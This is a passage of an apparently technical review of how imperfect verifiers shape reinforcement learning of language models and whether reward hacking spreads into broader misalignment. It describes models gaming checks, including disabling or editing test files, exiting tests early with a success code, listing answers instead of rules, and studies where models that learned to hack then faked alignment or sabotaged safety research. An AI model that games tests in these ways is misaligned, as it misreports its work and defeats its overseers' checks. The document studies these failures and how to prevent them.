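When J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero. When J is zero, the share has no systematic trend, and when J is negative, it grows until wrong answers dominate. In the example, J / σ is 0.7 / 0.50 = 1.40, compared with 2.04 for a perfect verifier, so training starts at about 69% of the speed it would have with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues describe the effect of verifier errors when J is positive as "rate, not fate", because the errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

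Gupta and Joshi confirmed the change of direction at J = 0 by simulating verifier errors while training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python. But real training stops before the policy reaches its final state. In these experiments, the model scored 20.8 with a clean verifier. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error a larger model tolerates. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and tested it on 90 others. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result for randomly chosen groups of answers. Final scores stayed within one percentage point of training without these errors when up to 20% of groups were reversed, and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates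 are imprecise. At 20%, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing every reward in a group is a fairly mild error. If the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 become 0, 1, 1 and 1, the advantages keep their sizes but change sign. When this happens to 20% of groups, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its normal value and keeps the correct sign. Plesner and colleagues also tried other error patterns, each with 10% of results reversed.

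| What the software reversed | Best validation score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| All results for a whole group | 0.891 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.893 |
| All results for single answers | 0.864 |
| Single test results | 0.854 |

Errors in single answers did more damage than reversing the rewards for a whole group, although most of these figures come from only two runs. One likely reason is that single-answer errors create false differences within a group. If all four answers are wrong, reversing all the rewards still leaves the rewards equal, so the group has no effect on training. If each reward is instead reversed independently with probability 10%, at least one wrong answer is rewarded about a third of the time, and training reinforces it.

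The software generated new errors each time the model attempted a problem. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments don't simulate persistent blind spots. They also tried two language models as verifiers, whose errors do depend on the answer. The best scores were 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

### When the verifier always accepts one wrong answer

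The formula for expected reward assumes that the false-positive rate stays constant as the policy changes. An error tied to one wrong answer breaks this assumption. Suppose the policy is again right 40% of the time and gives one wrong answer, X, 12% of the time. The verifier always accepts X and rejects every other wrong answer. Since X makes up a fifth of the wrong answers, the false-positive rate is still 0.2, and the expected reward is still 0.48.

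| Policy | Reward with random errors | Reward when the verifier always accepts X |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Always right | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Always answers X | 0.20 | 1.00 |

An audit before training would find the same error rates in both cases. But with the persistent error, the policy can earn the most reward by always being wrong. If it does, the false-positive rate rises to 1 and J falls from 0.7 to −0.1. Fixing the false negatives would only make the right answer earn as much reward as X, and by the equal-odds result, ideal training would then leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

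In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of both kinds in a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. Random errors mostly delayed learning. A verifier that rejected right answers in a common format also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the format.

Persistent false positives did lasting harm. One verifier accepted answers close to the right number. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly everything, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward and learning stalled. Another verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier.

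The words "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because they came with different behaviour. A model that began with "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum properly, but one that used "python" wrote code it couldn't run and invented the output. Invented output earned the reward every time, while careful arithmetic earned it only when it succeeded, so the model stopped doing arithmetic.

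Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage of outputs containing the trigger, calculated with the correct rewards. In tests with many three-token phrases, common phrases led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly faded before causing harm.

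A verifier with a lower error rate can even lead to worse results. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number, it made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. This was probably because the reward pushed the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate. The errors were planted deliberately in one arithmetic task, so the results show what persistent errors can do but not how often real errors have such effects.

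### Listing examples instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies an error that arises from the way people check logical rules. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels each one by whether it travels east. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Logically equivalent rules can look different, so a verifier usually applies the proposed rule to the given trains and checks the resulting labels.

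A model can pass this check without finding any rule, by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on. Some models did this. Others wrote the list as a rule that named particular cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal the shortcut, although a model might also use this form because the task asks for a rule.

Helff and colleagues exposed the shortcut, listing the names of trains and cars instead of giving a general rule, by changing the names and checking the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after "train0" becomes "t1", but a list of the old names fails. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had RLVR training, took the shortcut. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which the researchers classify as trained without RLVR, never did. Models took 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 in the ten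 harder ones. GPT-5-mini took none with low reasoning effort, 32 with medium effort and 84 with high effort.

These models differ in much more than RLVR, so the comparison can't establish the cause. A training experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained two copies of a base model with the Olmo 3 pipeline, changing only the verifier. Partway through training with the ordinary check, the reward began to diverge from the score after renaming, and the gap kept growing. When the reward required answers to remain correct after renaming, the gap stayed near zero. The loophole therefore caused the shortcut in this experiment, which covered one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle.

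### Cheating learned before reinforcement learning

The model in the train puzzles couldn't alter the check it exploited, but models in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) can. Their task is to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). The model receives one file with the problem and another that tests the solution, and it may edit both. It can solve the problem, change the target to something easier, or make the test always return "True".

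The training reward depends on whether the test passes. A separate program that does not affect training checks the answer against the original problem, so Khalifa and colleagues could count every case where the model earned the reward without solving the problem.

Of eight instruction-tuned models first trained with GRPO, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the loophole. The other six got better at the game itself, although the same loophole was available to them.

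Next, they took models that hadn't cheated, fine-tuned them on solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Developers often prepare models this way, keeping only the solutions that pass the tests. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and those solutions passed too. Of the 15,599 examples that remained, about 1.2%, or fewer than 200, contained cheating.

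After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%, and over 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. A few bad examples can therefore have a large effect, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

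The examples also affected how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to match a sum it could do.

Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating, to separate the effect of the proportion of bad examples from that of dataset size. Models trained on higher proportions started cheating earlier. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at every proportion, so its low rate in the first experiment didn't reflect a general resistance to cheating. Gupta and Joshi report that keeping only examples that truly solved the problem removed the inherited cheating.

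### Weak tests that did little measurable harm

Neither experiment shows what happens with an ordinary, slightly inadequate set of tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 MBPP problems. Five runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and five used roughly 100 automatically generated tests per problem. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis and the largest acceptable difference (1.5 percentage points) before seeing the results.

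The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the stronger tests. On held-out problems, however, the models trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. Both groups of models improved on the starting model.

The small difference can't be explained by the extra reward going to good programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests and found that 47.57% were truly wrong. Many of the rest failed because of faults in the stronger tests, such as invalid inputs or wrong expected answers. In two other model families, 45.37% and 62.78% of such programs were truly wrong.

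Training also didn't make these errors more common. Their share of the rewarded programs was stable from the first steps in two families and fell in the third. Zhang then sampled programs from the three models before training and checked them for 11 persistent errors. Nine of these errors were already at least as common among the wrong programs that passed the weak tests as they were after training. This suggests that the weak tests accepted mistakes the models already made and did not lead them to make new ones.

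Runs of 800 steps with two of the families showed no growth either, although for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase. The average may hide some harm. In the main family, models trained with the weak tests improved less on unseen problems whose own tests were weak, but in a second family they improved more. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may also be too weak to find exploits that a larger one would.

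### Why the results disagree

*Wrong the Same Way*, the November 2026 paper by Li and colleagues that describes RLVR as a filter, argues that the effect of a verifier's errors depends on how many prompts have the same wrong answer accepted. Suppose a verifier for multiplication wrongly accepts 97 on one problem out of 64. When the policy answers 97 on any of the other 63, it gets a below-average reward. The policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so those penalties also make 97 less likely on the problem where it is accepted. If the verifier accepts 97 on all 64 problems, there are no such penalties, and rewarding 97 on one problem makes it more likely on the others.

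One experiment used a tiny network that multiplies single digits. The network chooses among 100 possible answers to each of 64 problems, few enough to calculate every probability exactly. The verifier accepted one wrong answer to each problem, so the false-positive rate stayed constant while the number of problems sharing the same accepted wrong answer varied.

Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted probability. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the figure ended at 16.0% on average, too close to the starting value to count as an increase. In the shared case, it rose by 60 percentage points with a larger learning rate and by 66 with ordinary GRPO sampling. Sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference when each problem had its own copy of the network, which supports the explanation.

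How strongly training pushes a model toward a wrong answer depends on the number of prompts where the verifier accepts it, and also on how often the model already gives it on those prompts compared with prompts where the verifier rejects it. Developers should therefore look for mistakes that the model and the verifier share across many prompts. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors. Accuracy reached 98.7% when they removed the one wrong answer shared by all problems, and 90.9% when they removed wrong answers that differed between problems. With a larger learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

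This may explain some of the conflicting results. Disabling the test file in *Countdown-Code* works on every problem, as does writing "python" for a verifier that rewards the word, whereas the wrong programs in Zhang's study each fit a single problem. But those errors mostly persisted, although Li and colleagues' account predicts that they should shrink.

Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about language models, but their experiment uses a much simpler network, with 101,706 parameters and two-digit answers. A shared error in this network is an identical string, whereas a language model might cheat in the same way across differently worded answers. The researchers also deliberately introduced the errors through earlier training. At the largest learning rates, training reinforced even a wrong answer that was accepted on only one problem.

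### Right answers that the verifier rejects

False negatives are usually less dangerous than false positives because the policy gets no reward for triggering them. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo instead filled its answers with repeated English words, which made the language identification program misidentify the language. Learning was slow at first but recovered in both cases.

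Such workarounds require an alternative that the verifier accepts. If it rejects every answer in some subject, all the rewards for that subject are zero and teach the policy nothing about it. A verifier may also reject right answers mostly on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a model used as a verifier, without reference answers, that rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

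Rejecting correct answers does moderate harm in ordinary mathematics training. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct, often in an unexpected format or notation. In the same study, having a small language model recheck the answers that the rule had rejected raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5 and added 6% to the time per training step. The study didn't report how many wrong answers the small model accepted, so rechecking may have introduced some false positives.

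Changing a checker's settings can also make it reject fewer correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equal to the reference.

### Looking for errors before training

Developers can search for a verifier's false positives before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this with fuzzing, a software testing method that feeds a program many unusual inputs. Ray generated answers with known faults and ran them through a lenient verifier and a strict one. Any answer that only the lenient verifier accepted indicated a possible exploit.

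The careless mathematics verifier took the first number it found and accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28, and comparing numbers more exactly reduced it to zero. In a test of existing software, the popular checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All ten mentioned the right value without clearly giving it as the final answer, so a more lenient judge might have counted some as correct.

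A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 right ones. But it could parse only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify, so it might reject right answers in other formats. Fuzzing also finds only the faults triggered by inputs its author thinks to generate. Ray showed that simple search programs quickly exploited the carelessly written verifiers, but didn't train a language model against them.

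In Zhang's audit, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem before training, and Zhang counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. These counts predicted which problems would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The errors were concentrated in a few problems, so repairing the tests for the worst 18 of 250 problems would remove about half of the errors. The audit needs a stronger set of tests for comparison, and it measures the starting model, whose mistakes may change during training.

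Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) asked in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* whether an audit can predict what training will do. In their task, a model explains why rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action by naming the features that caused the decision, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered and compute the true score. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model with either this exact score or one of seven degraded verifiers.

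One degraded verifier checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Naming extra features never lowers this reward, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one example it named eight features when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871.

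Another verifier, used to train a model to explain decisions, checked only whether the model stated the right decision. The check was accurate, and the model had nothing to gain by cheating. But nearly every answer passed, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no learning signal, and the explanations didn't improve.

The audit measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. These measurements, together with a short trial run to see how soon the reward reached its maximum, predicted the type of failure but did not reliably predict its size. Verifiers that scored too high caused padding, while random errors weakened learning. The damage from padding appeared in all ten repeat runs, but it varied in size and was statistically clear in only seven.

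### Repairing the reward

Stronger tests, the obvious fix for code verifiers, removed the inflated reward in Zhang's experiment but did little to improve the models' ability. Adding tests can also introduce new errors. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote tests to repair a benchmark, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Renaming checks don't need a second set of answers and don't affect genuine rules. They do need a change to the task that keeps right answers right and makes the shortcut fail. Such a change is easy to find when names are arbitrary, as in the train puzzles, but many tasks have none. Renaming checks also can't detect wrong answers that don't depend on the names.

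If an accurate verifier takes too many resources to use at every training step, a developer can use it for some of them. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used one every ten steps, models that would have plateaued mostly kept improving, but with a delay. To prevent collapse, they had to use it every second step. The models usually kept the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so they might exploit the trigger word again if the accurate verifier were removed.

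Some outside information of this kind is necessary. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no one can tell from the training record alone whether a verifier accepts wrong answers. Two tasks can have the same prompts, answers and verdicts even if every accepted answer is right in one task and some are wrong in the other. Training proceeds identically on both, so no analysis of the record can distinguish them. A person or model reading the logs can still detect cheating, but only by using outside knowledge of what a right answer looks like.

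Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, which establish whether some of the accepted answers are really right. Let g be the gradient that increases acceptance, and h the gradient that increases the probability of accepted errors. Subtracting h from the update would discourage the errors, but might also make right answers less likely. So they first remove the part of h that points along g:

update = g − λ · (h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) · g)

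The correction is now perpendicular to g, so for a small step it doesn't change how much acceptance grows. Any probability it takes from accepted errors therefore goes to right answers. Suppose g = (1, 0), h = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 1. Without the correction, a small step raises accepted errors by 0.6 units and right answers by 0.4. With the correction, the update is (1, −0.8), which lowers accepted errors by 0.04 units and raises right answers by 1.04.

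One test of the method used a task in which a model replaces digits according to given rules and the verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so a model could pass by copying it. Qwen2-0.5B was first fine-tuned on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers raised it to 95.2%.

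A random quarter was probably enough because all the errors were of the same kind. A sample of that size might miss rare or varied exploits. The guarantee also assumes that the verifier never rejects a right answer, but the mathematics checkers in the first table do so fairly often. Mistakes in the audits would weaken the correction.

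## Whether reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

A model that exploits a faulty verifier gets reward without doing the task correctly. Learning to do this might also change how the model behaves elsewhere. People make three different claims about this, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model repeats a hack on similar tasks | Hacking on new tasks with the same loophole |
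| The model forms a general habit of gaming tests | Hacking through loopholes that were not in its training |
| The model becomes misaligned in unrelated matters | Harmful conduct where there is no test to game, compared with a model that had similar training but didn't learn to cheat |

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a model that learns a local shortcut can go on to pursue whatever an evaluator rewards and, in some cases, to deceive strategically. A model may also learn the shortcut without its behaviour changing more broadly.

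### A habit of gaming tests

In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic game with an editable test file, the models that cheated most did so by disabling the test. Khalifa and colleagues then gave their trained models Python problems from HumanEval and showed them a few of the tests. The models cheated by writing the expected answers to those tests into their programs. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any training to 38% afterwards for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Because this exploit was new, the models had learned more than a single trick. Penalising cheating during training on the game reduced Qwen2.5-7B's share from 38% to 15%, which suggests that cheating in the game caused much of the transfer.

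How far reward hacking spreads depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on some exploits and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models hacked more whether or not they were prompted to, but Qwen models hacked more only when prompted to.

In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a varied set of hackable coding environments. Both models then hacked more often in environments they had not seen, and GPT-OSS invented new exploits during training, such as replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. But the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then gave up. In a maze task, they could have found and gamed the reward function by looking through the files, but they rarely looked. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had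 learned a set of tricks rather than a strong drive to maximise reward.

### Anthropic's experiment

Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that results from training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Researchers first reported it in 2025. After supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples of insecure code, models gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Later that year, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it also arose from reinforcement learning, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

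The researchers trained models on coding environments from Anthropic's own production training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) lists the three hacks. A program could stop the tests early with a success code, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. Claude seldom found the hacks unaided, according to Yudelson and Ivanov, so the researchers either described them in the prompt or first trained the model on synthetic documents, such as invented articles, that discussed them.

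After learning to hack, the models misbehaved in tests unrelated to passing code. They faked agreement with their training, sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that presenting the hacks as permitted during training reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%. Later preference training removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

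### A replication with an open model

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems, using a prompt that described the available hacks. The models that learned to hack did so almost every time by the end of training. Misalignment rose as they began to hack, but there was no such rise in runs where the model never learned to hack.

The runs without hacking are a weak control because the researchers had deliberately made the tests wrong. A program that didn't exploit the tests could rarely pass, so these runs provided little reward to learn from. Runs in which the prompt described hacking as acceptable are a better comparison. Those models also learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack.

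Both studies use artificial evaluations. In some of Jose and Stastny's scenarios, the model has an opportunity to harm a fictional colleague or obstruct a monitoring system for its own benefit, and another language model judges the result. Such tests can detect a change in the model, but they don't measure how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

### What the model might learn about itself

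The proposed explanation is that when a model is rewarded for conduct it represents as cheating, it learns that it is the kind of agent that cheats. Its original training text associates cheating with other bad behaviour, so reinforcing the cheating also strengthens the other behaviour.

As a simple illustration, suppose the model is a mixture of two characters. A trustworthy one has 95% of the weight and hacks 2% of the time, while an untrustworthy one has 5% of the weight and hacks 60% of the time. The untrustworthy character then produces 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.019), or 61%, of all hacks, so rewarding hacks mostly strengthens that character. If the prompt permits hacking and both characters hack 60% of the time, the untrustworthy one produces only 5% of the hacks, and rewarding them leaves the balance between the characters unchanged.

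This is the reasoning behind inoculation prompting. Anthropic describes the method as explicitly requesting the undesired behaviour in the training prompts, then using the model with ordinary prompts. The results above fit that reasoning well, because the models earn reward for the same hacks but the prompt changes what those hacks mean.

If what a model has learned to associate with a hack affects how far misalignment spreads, telling the model that hacking is wrong should make it spread further. This happened in Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiments, but Arun Jose could not reproduce it with supervised fine-tuning (*How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?*, 2026). Yudelson and Ivanov used reinforcement learning and told a model that hacking was a sign of a broken and unsafe system. Hacking dipped briefly and then returned, and results on their misalignment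 tests barely changed.

Inoculation may also work through an effect that doesn't depend on what the prompt means. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, show that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can tie a learned trait to the contexts where that prompt appears, so the model looks better without it. Meaning still seems to have some effect, since *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts requesting the bad trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did. In its three models, strong inoculation lowered the rate from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

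Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can leave hidden misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, harmless instructions such as being truth-seeking brought misalignment back. In another test, they used an inoculation prompt while training the model to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When they put that prompt back after training, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, which may partly explain why inoculation did better in Anthropic's experiment.

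### Changing what the model says it believes

Jose and Stastny tried to teach a model in advance to see reward hacking as harmless. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then described hacking favourably, even when challenged, and approved of its own hacks.

After reinforcement learning, the prepared model was more misaligned than models without this preparation. Its individual runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while runs of the other models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Some misalignment appeared before reinforcement learning, mostly in one scenario, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that scenario.

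Documents could change the effect of learning to hack when there was no existing association to overcome. In a second experiment, the documents linked hacking with judging actions by their consequences, and models that then learned to hack gave more consequence-based answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that the first set of documents strengthened the existing link between hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it. If so, a model's stated opinion of cheating does not reliably predict how learning to cheat will change the model.

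### Honest mistakes that earn reward

If the explanation is right, rewarding an honest mistake should also do less harm than rewarding a deliberate hack. Zhang trained models with weak tests that accepted wrong but honest-looking programs, and exploitation didn't increase. He points out that such errors don't have the meaning that cheating does, but he did not test for wider misalignment.

The closest evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning and is mixed. In the original work on insecure code, models trained on the same code showed no broad misalignment when the user in the training prompts asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Dubiński and colleagues later found misalignment in 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers when the question resembled those training prompts, though GPT-4o showed very little.

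The results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) are harder to reconcile with the prediction. It fine-tuned models on subtle or severe errors in mathematics, programming and medicine, and the subtle errors often raised dishonesty about as much as the severe ones. Training on a plausible error may still amount to training deception if the model can already produce the right answer, so this doesn't isolate the effect of honest mistakes. None of these studies compared the misalignment caused by deliberate hacks and by honest errors under the same reinforcement learning.

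### Hacking without wider misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov's models hacked their rewards heavily but scored close to zero on six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study. The only exception was a scenario that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed even before training. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, because supervised fine-tuning on bad examples produced it.

One possible reason is that these models had seen no descriptions of the hacks. Such descriptions, in documents or prompts, may lead a model to treat many separate tricks as one kind of misconduct. If so, the descriptions in Anthropic's experiment helped cause the spread. Yudelson and Ivanov also suggest that their varied environments encouraged separate tricks instead of a single identity as a cheat, or that they trained too little. The experiments also used different models and environments, so comparing them can't separate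 these causes.

Other attempts have given weak or inconsistent results. Yudelson and Ivanov describe an earlier open-source reproduction in which models reliably learned to hack but did not reliably become misaligned, and Jose and Stastny note that the same reproduction found no measurable benefit from inoculation. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post knew of several private, unpublished attempts that had failed, which would make the published evidence look stronger than it is. Reward hacking can lead to broad misalignment in some settings, but these results give no reason to expect it whenever a model learns to hack.

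### Hacking passed between agents

Hacking can also spread without further training when one coding agent builds on another's work. Hu and colleagues trained small open models to hack, then gave their passing programs to untrained agents as references for different tasks. They counted a program as a hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the leaky tests and failed a strict check. The table gives the percentage of the receiving agents' programs that were hacks.

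| Receiving model | Configuration-file hack, 3 references | Configuration-file hack, 10 references | Early-exit hack, 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The configuration file probably spread better because it resembles ordinary test software. A low rate may mean that a model refused to copy the hack or that it couldn't, though GPT-5.5 probably could.

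The hack sometimes kept passing from agent to agent after its original source had left. Suppose each agent sees k references, a small fraction x of which are hacks, and an agent that sees one hack copies it with probability θ. If agents otherwise pass the tests with probability u, the fraction of hacks in the next round is roughly k · θ · x / u. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, hacks spread when u is below 0.5 and die out when it is above. This helps to explain why hacks persisted on hard tasks, where there were few genuine solutions to dilute them. Across nine chains in which copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on the early-exit hack, justifications for the hack in the code also became more common and more persuasive.

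This kind of imitation doesn't change the receiving model's parameters, so it isn't evidence that the model has become misaligned. Reviewing the code before delivery reduced the number of hacks, but separate reviewing agents also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Holding the default persona in place

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, offer a related account of how learned behaviour spreads. A persona here is the character a model adopts under a given prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models, behaviour spread more widely when the training prompt produced internal states similar to those of the model's default persona. This suggests a remedy, which is to train under one prompt while holding behaviour under the default prompt close to the reference model:

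loss = RL loss under the training prompt + w · KL(π ‖ π_ref) under the default prompt

The experiment used Qwen3-4B, programming problems, and a grader that let the model define its own test. The table gives percentages. The first two columns use the standard training prompt. Inoculation replaced that prompt during training with one that encouraged hacking.

| Training | Correct solutions | Hacking | Hacking when the prompt forbids it |
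|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO | 45.4 | 49.8 | 53.6 |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with inoculation | 39.1 | 42.7 | 39.1 |
| GRPO with persona regularisation | 44.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

An ordinary KL penalty strong enough to stop the hacking also prevented most of the learning. Persona regularisation kept most of the gain, although accuracy varied by several points between runs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that persona regularisation made hacks too rare for reinforcement learning to discover and reinforce. The experiment used one small model and one loophole, and it measured hacking but not misalignment in unrelated areas.

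### Preventing, reframing or repairing

Preventing hacks addresses the cause but requires a way to recognise them. Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing cheating from the examples used before reinforcement learning worked best, and the model solved about 78% of problems. Penalising edits to the files also worked, and needed only a program that detected tampering. Forbidding the hack in the prompt reduced cheating but made the model worse at solving the problems, and the stricter prompt reduced correct solutions to zero.

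Reframing is useful when developers can't find every loophole, but the model still hacks during training. Developers also need some idea of what the model will learn. Jose found that simple inoculation prompts that worked in toy settings did not scale to more realistic ones. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* replaces the prompt with a small set of added weights that carry the unwanted trait during training. It reports that this suppresses traits more strongly than prompting does, including traits that are hard to bring out with a prompt.

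Later preference training can fix a model's behaviour in the situations it covers but not in others, as Anthropic's results on chat and agent tasks show. Dubiński and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind after fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared, but they were about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. Developers therefore need to test a repaired model in settings that resemble the training where it learned to cheat.
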